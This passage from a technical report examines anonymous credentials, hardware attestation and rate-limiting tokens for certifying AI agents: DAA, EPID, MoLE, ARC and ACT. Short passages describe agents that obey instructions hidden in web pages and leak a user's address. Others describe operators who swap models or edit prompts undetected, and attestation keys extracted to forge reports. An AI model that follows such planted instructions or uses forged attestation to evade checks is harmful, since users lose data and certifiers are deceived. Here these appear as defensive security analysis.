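2. The chip and the computer together prove in zero knowledge that they have a valid signature on some secret *f*.
3. The chip also computes *N* = ζ^*f* from a number ζ, called the base, and proves that the exponent is the same *f*.
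4. The challenge for the whole proof includes a fresh attestation key, so the proof acts as a signature on that key. The chip can then use the key to sign reports on its software.

The chip can choose the base at random each time, or derive it from a *basename*, usually the verifier's name. Suppose *f* is 7, each value is the remainder after division by 23, and the shop's name gives the base 2 while the clinic's gives 3. The shop's value is 13, because 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13, and the clinic's is 2, because 3⁷ = 2,187 = 95 × 23 + 2. Each site gets the same value at every visit, so it can recognise the chip. To tell that 13 and 2 came from the same chip, the sites would have to work out the exponent, which is easy here but impractical with the 1,632-bit modulus that Camenisch suggests.

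The basename can also include the day's date, so that the clinic could recognise the assistant later the same day but not the next day. With a random base, even the same site cannot link two signatures.

The value *N* also lets sites detect stolen keys that have been published. Suppose a chip with the secret 7 picks the random base 4 and sends the remainder of 4⁷, which is 8. If someone has extracted and published the secret, any site can do the same calculation, get 8, and reject the signature. But the same check works on old records, so once a chip's secret is public, anyone with an archive of its signatures can link them all.

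Every DAA signature contains such a value, even with a random base, so DAA has the same weakness against a large quantum computer as BBS pseudonyms. Anyone with such a computer could recover *f* from each recorded signature and sort the signatures by chip.

The chip is small and slow, so it performs only the operations that involve its secret, and the computer does the rest. Malware on the computer cannot sign without the chip, but it can take away the user's privacy by adding an identifier to each message. Camenisch notes that the privacy returns once the user removes the malware.

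The scheme was difficult to build into products. In *One TPM to Bind Them All*, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found severe shortcomings in the interfaces for DAA in the newer TPM 2.0 standard. The published security proofs were incorrect, and the interfaces let an outsider make the chip compute with its secret in ways that weakened its security.

### Intel's EPID

DAA can reject a stolen key only after someone publishes it, and a careful thief would keep it private. With random bases, no site could then recognise the thief's signatures. With fixed basenames, a site could refuse a suspicious value, but it couldn't warn other sites because the same key gives each site a different value.

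Brickell and Li (2007) closed this gap in *Enhanced Privacy ID* with EPID, a scheme for Intel. A chip can prove that it did not make any of the signatures on a published list, so a revocation manager can block a key without knowing it or learning whose it is. By design, nobody can open a signature to identify the signer. Brickell and Li also proposed the scheme for driving licences, so that a restaurant could check that a guest was of legal age without being able to tell if the same guest returned the next night.

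Intel's EPID has been deployed more widely than any other anonymous credential in this report. Intel's *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* reported more than 2.5 billion issued between 2008 and 2016, and RFID Journal's *Intel Unveils New Approach to IoT Scaling, Security* later reported over 2.7 billion. One public key typically covered millions of private keys, so each chip had a large anonymity set.

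Intel also used EPID to sign reports from SGX, its enclave technology. A verifier sent each report to an Intel web service, which checked that a member of a valid group had signed it. Intel offered an unlinkable mode with random bases and a linkable mode with a fixed base, and recommended the linkable mode as protection against compromised chips. Even in the unlinkable mode, Intel's service received every report, so Intel could see which verifiers were active and when.

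Intel ended the service on 2 April 2025, and its newer products support only reports signed with ECDSA. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, a guide to the replacement, explains why some customers needed another method. Some were reluctant to outsource trust decisions, some ran distributed systems that worked better without a single point of verification, and some had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy. A company that runs thousands of its own servers may well want to know which one sent a report. The main market for enclaves had moved from personal computers to data centres, where a machine's owner has less reason to hide its identity.

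### What current chips reveal

Verifiers can link attestation reports that come from the same current Intel processor. Each processor has a certified signing key, which is unique to the device and its current security version according to enclaive, a company that sells enclave software. A separate platform identifier stays the same when the firmware changes. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the signing key derives from a root key that is different in every processor and known to Intel. The same Intel certificate service covers SGX and TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

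The default AMD key is just as revealing. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines it as unique to each chip and firmware version. Updating the firmware changes the key but not the hardware ID in its certificate. A verifier or server uses that ID to request the certificate from AMD, so AMD can see which chips people are asking about unless they keep copies of the certificates.

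AMD offers a more private alternative for cloud companies. Its *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a signing key unique to a cloud provider and firmware version, with a certificate that names the provider instead of the chip. If nothing else in the report identifies the chip, verifiers can't distinguish a machine from the provider's other machines with the same processor model and firmware. enclaive found that Amazon's cloud signs with this provider key, while Microsoft's and Google's use the per-chip key. Software on a virtual machine can request either key, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, but the provider key is available only if the provider has loaded it. The provider key brings back some of the danger of a shared key, since a leak would cast doubt on all of the provider's machines.

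AI accelerators add a second report to the processor's. According to ACM Queue, a confidential NVIDIA GPU produces a signed set of measurements during startup and connects to the driver in the processor's enclave. Intel recommends checking both reports together. Its Trust Authority service checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's to an NVIDIA service, and issues one token with the combined result. NVIDIA's switch trays, which connect GPUs to each other, ship with an attestation key and certificates for the individual device. A developer should assume that GPU reports are linkable in the same way unless NVIDIA documents a private mode for them.

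Linkable reports could undo the protection of the last section's fresh commitments. If the developer that supplies an insurer and two rival banks serves the insurer and one bank from the same machine, both receive reports with the same hardware ID. The developer could have a service such as Intel's check the reports and give customers only its token, with anything that identifies the machine removed. But this would bring back the privacy authority, which sees every transaction. Or the developer could prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid report. Intel's and AMD's chips sign their reports with ECDSA, and Longfellow can hide such signatures. But the proof would have to cover the whole certificate chain, including the RSA signatures on AMD's certificates. Customers could also no longer refuse a chip known to be compromised unless the proof ruled it out.

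### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known AI service to combine attested servers with unlinkable users is the one in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which runs models too large for a phone. The user wants evidence that the server runs software that protects their data, and Apple wants evidence that the request comes from one of its customers. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, names the three parts of the design as anonymous authorisation, hardware attestation and public records of the software. They fit together like this:

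1. The phone authenticates to Apple and gets blind signatures on random numbers. Each is a one-use token, like those in Chaum's scheme.
2. The phone checks the servers' attestation reports against the public record of software releases.
3. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it, attaches a token, and sends it through a relay that hides the phone's network address.
4. The server checks the token and answers without learning whose request it was.

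IronCore Labs, a data-security company, notes that the requests contain no user identifiers, not even encrypted ones, and that Apple's Private Relay service uses the same blind signatures.

Linkable server reports do no harm here, because Apple owns all the servers and has no reason to hide them from phones. Only the user needs unlinkability, and the tokens provide it. An AI company that serves the public under its own name could use the same arrangement, but the developer with rival clients could not, because it needs to hide its servers.

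The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the design in *PCC* (2024) and praised its "non-targetability": an attacker who breaks into one server cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it. This also limits the damage if the hardware leaks. But the company warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could in principle certify a key for a machine that runs different software, and phones would accept it. If the servers were Intel enclaves in another company's cloud, the same deception would require Intel and that company to cooperate.

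Apple has tried to reduce this problem by releasing a security guide and a research environment in which outsiders can examine the software, as its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes. Apple (2026) also published a report on the system that provisions the servers, covering May 2025 to April 2026, in which its management vouches for the controls. Users have to trust this report as they would any other corporate assurance.

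### Lending a credential

Unlinkability makes it easier to lend a credential without being caught. If an operator gives its credential to a hundred uncertified agents, the sites they visit see valid proofs with no repeated key to raise suspicion. Camenisch describes the same problem with newspaper subscriptions, which people share by giving friends their passwords. He proposes tying the credential to the DAA secret in a TPM, so that a friend would need the subscriber's laptop to use it.

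A secret in a chip prevents copying, but the owner of the machine can still run different software on it. The certifier of an AI agent therefore needs to tie the credential to a measurement as well. It can do this when it issues the credential:

1. The enclave loads the agent, which generates the credential's secret and requests a report from the chip.
2. The certifier checks that the measurement belongs to the version it tested.
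3. The certifier signs the secret without seeing it, using the blind form of BBS, and encrypts the result to the enclave's key.
4. The agent makes presentations from inside the enclave, and its software has no function for exporting the secret.

Intel's documents describe the delivery step, in which another party can send credentials directly to an enclave over an encrypted channel once the enclave has attested itself. The sequence also works with chips whose attestations can be linked, because only the certifier sees the hardware ID, and it cannot match the credential to later presentations. The sites have to trust that the certifier checked the hardware, but they already trust it to have tested the agent.

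The certifier has to examine what the measured software will sign. If the enclave contains only a signing program, an uncertified agent outside it can send requests and receive valid proofs. The enclave should therefore contain the whole agent and produce proofs only for connections that the agent opens itself. Even then, an outside system could tell the certified agent which pages to visit and what to type. No measurement can prevent this, since agents are meant to follow instructions, but the certified agent would still apply its own safeguards to each instruction.

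The operator can also change parts of the agent after the measurement. Nguyen and Husain (2026) note in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* that swapping the model, tampering with a tool or editing the prompt leaves the agent's key and certificate unchanged. They ran attacks in a simulated federation of organisations whose agents call each other. Without checks, the federation never stopped a model swap and stopped edited prompts only 27% of the time, when the model happened to refuse. Their remedy compares the model, the tools and a hash of the agent's instructions with approved values before the agent acts, and it stopped both attacks every time.

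These results show that such checks catch an unapproved configuration if the report on it is honest. A dishonest operator might still be able to fake the report, because the prototype made the comparisons in the same process, without hardware attestation. The design also sends the configuration record to the receiving organisation. A personal assistant's instructions may include its user's name and preferences, so the hash in that record could be unique and link the assistant's visits. The certifier should check the configuration and keep the hash out of presentations, repeating the check whenever the instructions change.

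According to NVIDIA, attestation is typically a one-time event at startup. A startup report doesn't show whether an agent later followed hidden instructions on a web page. Credentials that expire after a day would force regular checks, but a certifier would have to check every copy of the agent each day and approve each software update in advance.

All of this relies on the hardware resisting attacks by its owner, who is the adversary in the case of lending. Phala (2025), a company that ran services in SGX enclaves, abandoned the technology after the WireTap researchers extracted attestation keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory on older servers. With such a key, an operator can forge a report that any software is the certified agent. Remote attacks also exist. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) describes a way for a cloud provider to convince a third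 party that a protected machine had secure, up-to-date firmware when it did not, and proposes small design changes that would let the third party detect this.

The hardware ID limits the damage, because the certifier sees it each time it issues a credential. The certifier can cap the number of credentials per chip and refuse a chip whose key has leaked, though it cannot recognise credentials already in use. It could also accept only machines in large data centres, where the agent's operator has no physical access. AMD's provider key, whose certificate names the cloud company, would be convenient evidence of this. But people who run an agent on a computer at home would then be unable to get a credential.

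## Many certifiers and many verifiers on the open web

People who run an agent at home might still find a certifier with other conditions, perhaps one that tests the agent over a remote connection and limits each customer to a few copies. That would help only at sites that accept this certifier, and each site decides for itself. The clinic may insist on a laboratory that tests agents with medical data, while the shop may accept any certifier that keeps out spammers. The schemes described so far work well when one certifier serves a group of verifiers that all trust it, but on the open web nobody can get every site to agree on a certifier in advance.

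### What a certifier's name reveals

An ordinary anonymous credential hides the holder but not the certifier, because a site has to know whose public key to check the proof against. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, points out that this leaks information, since the site can infer that the visitor meets that certifier's conditions. If a charity certified agents for blind people, every shop that saw the charity's key could infer that its customer was probably blind. If the certifier is a website where the user has an account, the site checking the proof can tell from the key that the user has been there.

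An agent's combination of certifiers reveals more about it than any one certifier does. Suppose there are 20 certifiers and each agent has credentials from five of them. There are 15,504 possible sets of five, so a site that learned an agent's set would gain almost 14 bits of information, enough to single out most agents in a population of a few thousand.

Privacy Pass, the IETF's protocol for one-use anonymous tokens, can avoid this by letting several parties examine users while one shared issuer signs all the tokens. Mozilla reports that the protocol works well where a few companies have agreed who issues tokens and who accepts them, as in Apple's relay service, a Chrome feature that hides network addresses, and the search engine Kagi. Schlesinger and colleagues doubt that a shared issuer can serve the whole web. The issuer would have to coordinate every change in its list of examiners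 with the sites that rely on it, and a careful examiner has little to gain by sharing a signature with a careless one.

### From endorsement to local credential

MoLE, which Schlesinger (Google), Jackson (Mozilla) and Meunier (Cloudflare) published in July 2026, instead lets each verifier choose its own certifiers and hides which of them the holder used. In MoLE, the certifier is called an Anchor, the holder a Client and the verifier a Moderator. A Moderator may be the site itself or a company that screens visitors for many sites. The certifier gives the holder an *endorsement*, which the holder exchanges with the verifier for a *local credential* that works only with that verifier.

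The personal assistant would use MoLE at the clinic like this:

1. The assistant passes the certifier's test and picks a random serial number. The certifier signs the number without seeing it. This endorsement is valid for a fixed period, say a month.
2. When the assistant first asks the clinic for a page, the clinic replies with a challenge that lists the public keys of the certifiers it accepts.
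3. The assistant shows the serial number and proves that one of the listed certifiers signed it, without revealing which. The proof depends on a hash of the challenge, so nobody can replay it in answer to a different one.
4. The clinic checks the proof and the period, and confirms that it has not seen the serial number before. It then issues a local credential, which it will not be able to recognise later.
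5. With each further request, the assistant presents the local credential. The clinic learns only whether the credential meets its condition, and it sends a replacement with the reply.

If the assistant collected the endorsement well in advance, the certifier could not link it to the assistant even by pooling records with the clinic, because the certifier never saw the serial number. The local credential can also contain a hidden counter, which the clinic can raise or lower without reading it.

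If the clinic and the shop hire the same company as their verifier, one local credential works at both. Good behaviour at the shop then improves the assistant's access at the clinic, although neither site can link the visits. Mozilla would limit each site to a single verifier. Otherwise a site could ask for credentials from dozens of verifiers and recognise a visitor by which ones the visitor has.

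MoLE was designed to limit traffic, and a MoLE certifier need not test anything. For example, a VPN company could endorse its subscribers, because an attacker would have to pay for each extra subscription. Schlesinger and colleagues treat proof of eligibility, such as group membership, as a secondary goal and leave more elaborate conditions to other documents. A safety certificate needs the same cryptography, but some of the design's reassurances apply only when the purpose is to limit traffic.

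### Proving that one of several certifiers signed

The third step uses an "or" proof, which extends the Schnorr proof from the section on credentials. To simplify, suppose that having a signature from a certifier means knowing the secret number *s* behind a point *S*, with a different point for each certifier. The assistant knows one of these secrets and must hide which one.

Anyone who knows the challenge *c* in advance can fake a Schnorr proof. They pick the response *z* first and then compute *K* = *zG* − *cS*, which makes the verifier's equation *zG* = *K* + *cS* come out right. The assistant does this for every certifier except its own. With ordinary numbers in place of points, remainders after division by 101 and *G* = 1, let the first certifier's point be 20 and the second's 45. The assistant has a signature from the first:

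1. For the second certifier, it picks the challenge 6 and the response 50, and computes *K*₂ = 50 − 6 × 45 = −220, which leaves the remainder 83.
2. For the first certifier, it picks a random *k* = 12, so *K*₁ = 12.
3. It hashes 12, 83 and the clinic's challenge. Suppose the result is 10.
4. The two separate challenges must add up to 10, so the first certifier's challenge has to be 4. The response is 12 + 4 × 20 = 92.

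The clinic checks that 92 = 12 + 4 × 20, that 83 + 6 × 45 = 353 leaves a remainder of 50, and that 4 + 6 = 10. The assistant could choose one challenge freely, but the hash then determined the other, so the assistant needed at least one real secret. The clinic cannot tell which one, because the assistant could have chosen either challenge. More computing power would not help, so this privacy would hold even against quantum computers.

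The proof contains a challenge and a response for each certifier, which together take 64 bytes on a 256-bit curve. In this simplified version, the proof is about 1.3 kilobytes for a list of 20 certifiers and 64 kilobytes for a list of 1,000. Schlesinger and colleagues provisionally call their own version IHAT, for Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Token. They have not finished the document that defines its cryptography. IHAT uses P-256, a curve that Google and Mozilla are now moving away from.

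In their alternative, the holder uses Longfellow to prove, in one circuit, that it has an ordinary certificate with a valid signature from one of the listed certifiers. However, a certifier that doesn't take part in MoLE does not control how many endorsements a holder can get.

### One exchange per period

Because the proof hides the holder, a verifier needs another way to stop an agent from exchanging one endorsement for many local credentials. In IHAT, the serial number serves as a *nullifier*, a random-looking value that exposes a second use. The clinic stores the nullifiers from the current period and refuses any repeat. When the period ends, the endorsements expire and the clinic can delete its list. A shorter period keeps the list shorter, but it also shrinks each holder's anonymity set because fewer endorsements are valid at once.

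An existing certificate has no blindly signed serial number, so the Longfellow circuit has to calculate a nullifier. In the July draft, the nullifier is *N* = F(*k*, *period*), where *k* is a secret tied to the certificate. This is the same form as a per-site pseudonym, with the period in place of the site. Each certificate therefore gives exactly one nullifier per period.

The formula does not include the verifier, so if the assistant uses its certificate at the shop and the clinic in the same month, both receive the same *N* and can match the two visits as easily as they matched its public key in the first example. Rescorla and Barnes write that the mechanism "does not appear to include the Moderator's identity" and worry that this could stop holders from reusing an endorsement. The loss of privacy seems more serious, since reusing an endorsement would break the unlinkability that MoLE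 is meant to provide.

Their own design uses *N* = F(*k*, *verifier's domain name*, *period*). The clinic still catches a second exchange in the same month, and the shop gets an unrelated value. Rescorla and Barnes cite an entry about the omission in the MoLE project's public issue tracker, but the July version still seems to be the only published one, and anyone who implements it as written would reproduce the fault. Until the formula changes, a careful holder would have to use a separate certificate for each verifier.

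### One expensive proof, then many cheap ones

A site could skip the local credential and ask for a Longfellow proof with every request. Rescorla and Barnes reject this because general proofs take far more computation and bandwidth than purpose-built credentials. If the assistant makes 200 visits a day to the same 40 sites, it makes 6,000 visits in a 30-day period. The original Longfellow system needed 1.17 seconds to prove a driving licence on a phone. At that speed, a proof for every visit would take almost two hours of computing, compared with 47 seconds for one proof per site.

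The later proofs take little computation partly because the verifier issues the local credential itself and can therefore use keyed verification. With keyed verification, whoever can check a credential can also forge it, but a clinic that forged its own local credentials would deceive only itself. If a thief steals the clinic's key, only the clinic is affected, whereas a thief with a certifier's key could create endorsements for every verifier that trusts that certifier.

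The split also prevents one verifier from changing the holder's standing with others, since an endorsement may go to many unrelated sites. The clinic can therefore record its opinion of the assistant only in its own credential.

Attackers could still flood a verifier with worthless proofs, forcing it to run the computationally heavy check on each one before rejecting it. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that the verifier first require the sender to solve a computing puzzle that takes at least as much work as the check.

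### Conditioning access on certification

Rescorla and Barnes apply this method to bots in their Anonymous Bot Authentication draft. An operator registers with one or more certifiers, whose published conditions might include being a registered company, controlling a domain name or paying $100. The certifier issues an ordinary signed token, and the bot uses the Longfellow proof to exchange it at any number of verifiers. With IHAT, the bot would need a new endorsement for each verifier, which could be impractical for a crawler that visits a million sites.

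A site could use this to require a safety test by accepting only certifiers that make the test a condition of approval. A bot would then prove that one of those certifiers had approved it. Sites could keep lists of bots to admit or refuse only in a limited form, by choosing which certifiers to accept.

In the basic version of their scheme, the site learns which certifier approved the bot. The scheme can optionally hide the certifier within a group whose members do equivalent vetting. Such groups suit safety certificates better than one large pool would. If six laboratories run the same test, the clinic should learn that the assistant passed, but not which laboratory tested it. A pool that also contained VPN companies would be useless to the clinic, because the proof would not show that anyone had tested the assistant.

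Rescorla and Barnes compare certifiers to the certificate authorities behind encrypted websites, a fairly small number of organisations on which millions of sites rely. A site could also act as its own certifier, but bots would not register with every small site. Registration could be worthwhile with a large company that delivers content for many sites. The company could not link a bot's visits to its registration. It could refuse a bot altogether, but could block it from a single customer's site only by running a separate verifier for that customer.

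### Access at the level of the weakest certifier

Suppose the shop accepts three certifiers and, from experience, would allow 1,000 requests a day to agents from the first, 200 to agents from the second and 20 to agents from the third. It cannot do so, because giving an agent 1,000 requests would reveal that it came from the first certifier. Every new agent has to start with the same allowance, and Mozilla concludes that the shop would in practice set it at the level the weakest certifier deserves, here 20 requests a day.

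Mozilla answers that the limit applies only at the start. The shop can raise the allowance of an agent that behaves well, so a good agent soon has what it needs. This is a fair answer if the worry is heavy traffic, since a week of moderate use is decent evidence about the next week. It is much weaker for a safety standard, because an agent that falls for instructions hidden in one web page out of 10,000 will probably behave perfectly for its first few hundred visits. If the clinic accepts one laboratory whose test is too easy, good behaviour will not make up for the lack of a stricter test, and the clinic should treat every certified agent as if it had passed only the easy one.

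Adding certifiers also helps abusers. Schlesinger and colleagues note that each endorsement becomes an independent local credential. If an abuser can make *X* requests before the verifier cuts off a credential, and has *E* endorsements, it can make *X* × *E* requests. With a limit of 20 requests per credential, an abuser with endorsements from 12 certifiers can make 240. A verifier therefore has reason to accept the fewest certifiers that cover its honest visitors, although a longer list better hides which certifier endorsed each holder.

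### Many policies, small crowds

The shop could avoid the weakest-certifier rule by sorting certifiers into classes, each with its own allowance, but this would reduce privacy. If 12,000 agents are spread evenly over 12 certifiers, an agent hides among all 12,000 in a single pool, among 3,000 with four classes of three certifiers, and among 1,000 if every certifier has its own allowance. Rescorla and Barnes accept that finer control worsens both privacy and convenience, and they most want to avoid bots regularly having to register with yet another certifier. If sites settle on a few policies, a bot can collect a few credentials and use them nearly everywhere.

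A dishonest site can work out which certifier approved a visitor by repeatedly narrowing the list of certifiers it accepts. With 16 certifiers, it could ask for a proof that the visitor's certifier is among a given eight, then repeat with half of whichever group contains it, and identify the certifier in four questions. As with other questions, holders should answer only if the site uses a published list that is the same for everybody and in a fixed order.

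A published list can include certifiers that do not exist. A site could list 20 keys and invent 19 of them, and it would then know that every agent that answered was certified by the one real certifier. A public log would not expose this, because every visitor would see the same false list. Schlesinger and colleagues name the problem in their draft but have not yet written the section meant to address it. A holder could count only certifiers it knows from elsewhere, but someone would then have to keep a register of genuine certifiers and would gain some of the power that the design is supposed to spread out.

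### Finding the bad certifier

Suppose one certifier on the shop's list starts selling endorsements to spammers. The shop sees more spam from certified agents but can't tell which certifier approved them. It could remove certifiers one at a time to see whether the spam stops, but each trial would shut out honest agents. Mozilla fears that sites without better information would accept only a few familiar certifiers, which would then become gatekeepers.

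Mozilla and Schlesinger and colleagues point to Prio, a method for adding up private values, as the likely remedy. Each agent would report its certifier in a form that nobody can read individually:

1. An agent from the second of three certifiers writes the list 0, 1, 0.
2. It splits each number into two random shares that add up to it, again keeping only remainders after division by 101. The 1 might become 37 and 65, and the zeros 80 and 21, and 14 and 87.
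3. It sends one share of each number to each of two servers, which independent organisations run. The shares at either server look random.
4. Each server adds up its shares over many visits. The two sums together give the number of visits from each certifier.

Real systems use a much larger number than 101, so that the totals fit. If the servers also make separate totals for visits that the shop judged abusive, the shop can compare the two sets and easily spot a problem certifier, such as one behind 5% of all visits but 60% of the abusive ones.

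MoLE does not yet include a scheme for feedback about certifiers, and that section of the architecture draft is only a one-sentence note of what to discuss. Any finished version will have to handle agents that lie about their certifier, since a spammer would blame a rival's certifier. Each report would need a proof that it matches the endorsement the agent used. The servers would also have to refuse to give totals for small groups of visits, because a total over one visit reveals that visit's certifier.

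Even a perfect score would reflect only the problems that sites notice. The shop can count spam, but it would rarely find out that an agent had obeyed a hidden instruction and sent its user's address to a stranger. A laboratory with a poor safety test could therefore have an excellent score. Judging the laboratories would require something closer to an inspection, such as a regulator sending them agents with known faults.

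### Gatekeepers

Google's Web Environment Integrity, abandoned in 2023, shows why Mozilla puts so much weight on an open choice of certifiers. It would have let a website ask for an attestation of the visitor's browser, operating system and device. The attester would have decided which systems counted as genuine, and each website could then have admitted only the browsers it liked. Mozilla argues that this would have made it virtually impossible to launch a new browser.

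Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, reveal much less. An Apple device receives a limited batch of one-use tokens, and sites cannot link them. Mozilla credits the system with showing that rate limits work, but objects that a token also shows that the visitor's device follows Apple's rules about acceptable software. Apple could not simply open the system to other certifiers, because privacy depends on the party that vouches for the device and the party that signs the tokens not comparing records. That may be reasonable to assume of a few known companies, but not if anyone can take on either role. According to Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, the difficulty of adding certifiers without harming privacy would concentrate control among a few. Mozilla has a stake in this, since it makes a browser but no popular phone or operating system, and such systems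 would leave it dependent on companies that do.

MoLE has several defences against the same outcome. Verifiers choose their certifiers independently, and new certifiers don't need permission from a dominant company to start. A visitor without an endorsement can fall back on a CAPTCHA or an account, so the worst case is roughly today's web. Schlesinger and colleagues also want clients to ignore some optional challenges at random, so that sites must keep working for visitors who have no credential.

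They concede that size still helps verifiers. A company that screens many sites sees more of each agent's behaviour, and a limit shared across more sites leaves less room for abuse. The trade magazine CBINEWS warns more broadly in *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) that the tokens could become a new barrier, with people having to negotiate with publishers before their software is accepted.

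The barrier would be higher for safety certificates. Almost any website with user accounts can vouch that an account is hard to multiply, but few organisations can test an AI agent, and tests cost money. Sites also couldn't fall back on CAPTCHAs, because solving one is no evidence that an agent is safe. If the clinic and most of its competitors demanded a test that only three laboratories offered, hiding the laboratory's name would protect the agent's user but would not reduce the laboratories' power. Sites could limit that power by requiring the test only where a failure would do real harm, such as for access to patient records, and leaving public pages open.

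### Status at the end of 2026

Support for an anonymous alternative grew at the IETF in late 2025. In the minutes of a November meeting on Web Bot Auth (IETF, 2025), Rescorla argues for protecting sites from heavy traffic instead of helping them tell particular bots apart. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a slide deck from the same month, Schlesinger mentions that Chrome and Firefox were exploring such tokens for the web, and that Cloudflare and Google were considering them to limit AI agents.

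The browser companies' project is called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT. According to Schlesinger (2026), Cloudflare hosted a workshop on it in London in May, where the participants combined their proposals into one architecture, the basis of MoLE. Their main use case, sparing users repeated checks, included browser agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge on a privacy-first* that Cloudflare announced the project in June with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft. Shopify helped to develop the technology, and the group plans to submit it for standardisation.

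MoLE is the PACT project's proposed protocol. The MoLE drafts came out on 6 July as individuals' work with no formal standing. The IETF has since opened a mailing list for MoLE outside any working group. The IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, and there seems to be no public record of a decision on MoLE there. The drafts expire on 7 January 2027 unless renewed.

Anonymous Bot Authentication is in a similar position. The agenda for the Web Bot Auth group's July meeting (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to it and to the draft for signed requests under an operator's name. The group adopted the signed-request draft in September. That fits its charter (IETF, *WG Action*), under which bots should be able to authenticate as belonging to a specific company or product. The anonymous draft remains an individual proposal and expires on 20 January.

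Biometric Update reports that on 5 November Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity proposed a third approach, Trusted Agent Delegation, which combines graduated levels of user identification with reputation and accountability. The two companies are forming a working group of agent builders, payment companies and firms that verify customers' identities. A site that wants to hold someone responsible for an agent's purchases may prefer this approach to MoLE, especially if it is available first.

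## Limiting and blocking a holder without identifying it

A site needs a name to charge someone for an agent's purchases, but it can respond to a badly behaved agent in many ways without one. The clinic can cap the assistant's requests, end its session, refuse it because of something it did last week, or make it forfeit money, all without recognising it. Each of these measures needs more elaborate cryptography than the one before.

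Suppose the shop and the clinic hire the same company to screen visitors, and each wants to allow an agent three requests a day. In one day the assistant asks the shop for three pages, the clinic for one, and then the shop for a fourth. The first four requests should succeed and the fifth should fail.

### A fixed supply of tokens

The simplest limit is a small supply of one-use Privacy Pass tokens. Cloudflare suggests that the AI platform behind an agent ration them by requiring users to log in and letting each collect, say, 100 tokens an hour. A platform that hands out too many risks its reputation, because the token issuer can stop trusting it.

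If the assistant has three tokens and uses them on its first three pages at the shop, it has none left for the clinic. If the two sites keep separate lists of used serial numbers, the assistant could show the clinic an old token, but the screening company would then see the same number twice and link the visits. With six tokens the assistant could visit both sites, but it could also use all six at the shop. These tokens can limit total use but cannot set a limit of three at each site. A site also cannot cancel them. It can refuse one request, but the holder's remaining tokens work until the issuer changes its key.

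With blind RSA, 1,000 requests also need about 500 KB of issuance traffic before the agent shows any tokens.

### One credential and a tag for each use

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), which Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026) describe in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, replace the pile of tokens with one credential that works a fixed number of times in each context. The context is a string that both sides know, such as the site's name and the date. The credential contains a secret number *m*₁ that the certifier signed without seeing it. For each presentation the holder takes a counter *n*, starting from 0 and staying below the limit, and computes

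tag = (*m*₁ + *n*)⁻¹ × *T*, where *T* = HashToGroup(context)

Here *T* is the context hashed to a curve point, and the formula divides it by *m*₁ + *n*. The holder sends the tag with a freshly randomised version of the credential and a commitment to the counter, and proves that the tag comes from the signed secret and that the hidden counter is below the limit. The site stores every tag and refuses repeats.

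In ordinary numbers, again keeping only remainders after division by 101, let the assistant's secret be 7, the shop's point for today 10 and the clinic's 25. The five requests go like this:

1. At the shop with counter 0, the tag is 10 ÷ 7 = 88, because 7 × 88 = 616 leaves the remainder 10.
2. At the shop with counter 1, the tag is 10 ÷ 8 = 77.
3. At the shop with counter 2, the tag is 10 ÷ 9 = 46.
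4. At the clinic with counter 0, the tag is 25 ÷ 7 = 18.
5. At the shop again, the assistant has no counter left. It cannot prove that 3 is below the limit, and counter 0 gives 88 again, which the shop refuses.

Without the secret, no one can match any of the four accepted tags to another. But if the assistant sent 88 twice, the shop would learn that one holder made both requests. Honest agents must therefore keep track of which counters they have used. Two copies of an agent that share a credential must agree on who uses which counter, and an agent restored from a backup could repeat one by accident.

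An earlier version, Yun and Wood (2025), *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, revealed the counter to the site. If the same counter arrived with two different tags, the site could tell that they came from different visitors, which shrank the anonymity set. Hiding the counter makes the message longer because the proof needs extra values for each binary digit of the limit. With 32-byte points and numbers, the formula in the 2026 draft gives 608 bytes for a limit of three and 1,632 bytes for a limit of 1,000.

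ARC's tags have the same weakness as BBS pseudonyms. Anyone with a quantum computer large enough to do the division could recover 7, 8 and 9 from the shop's records and 7 from the clinic's, and see that one agent had probably made all four visits. The IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC for this reason on 22 July 2026. The history of the companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), records that the group could not find an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against such a computer. Both drafts expired in September, leaving the leading text for keyed verification without a working group. Slides from an interim meeting of the IETF (2026) describe a variant that would stay unlinkable, but its computation grows in proportion to the limit instead of the limit's logarithm, so it does not suit high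 limits.

### A hidden balance that the site adjusts

ARC counts every request equally, although copying a whole catalogue burdens a site far more than loading one page. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let the verifier deduct different numbers of credits for different requests. ACT is the preferred way to implement the hidden counter in MoLE's local credentials.

In Schlesinger's draft with Jonathan Katz, the credential contains a balance and a random nullifier. To make a request, the holder reveals the nullifier and the amount the verifier wants to hold, and proves that the hidden balance covers it. The holder also sends a commitment to the remaining balance and a new nullifier. The verifier records the old nullifier, adds back any part of the held amount it chooses to return, and signs the result without seeing the total. The signed result is the holder's next credential.

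Suppose the screening company starts each agent with 10 credits, holds 4 for every request and returns 3 after an ordinary one:

1. The assistant loads a page at the shop. Its balance goes from 10 to 6, and back up to 9.
2. It loads another page, and its balance falls to 8.
3. Its third request looks like an attempt to copy the catalogue, so the company returns nothing. The balance is 4.
4. At the clinic, the company holds all 4 credits and returns 3.
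5. Back at the shop, the assistant would need 4 credits and has 3, so it cannot make the proof.

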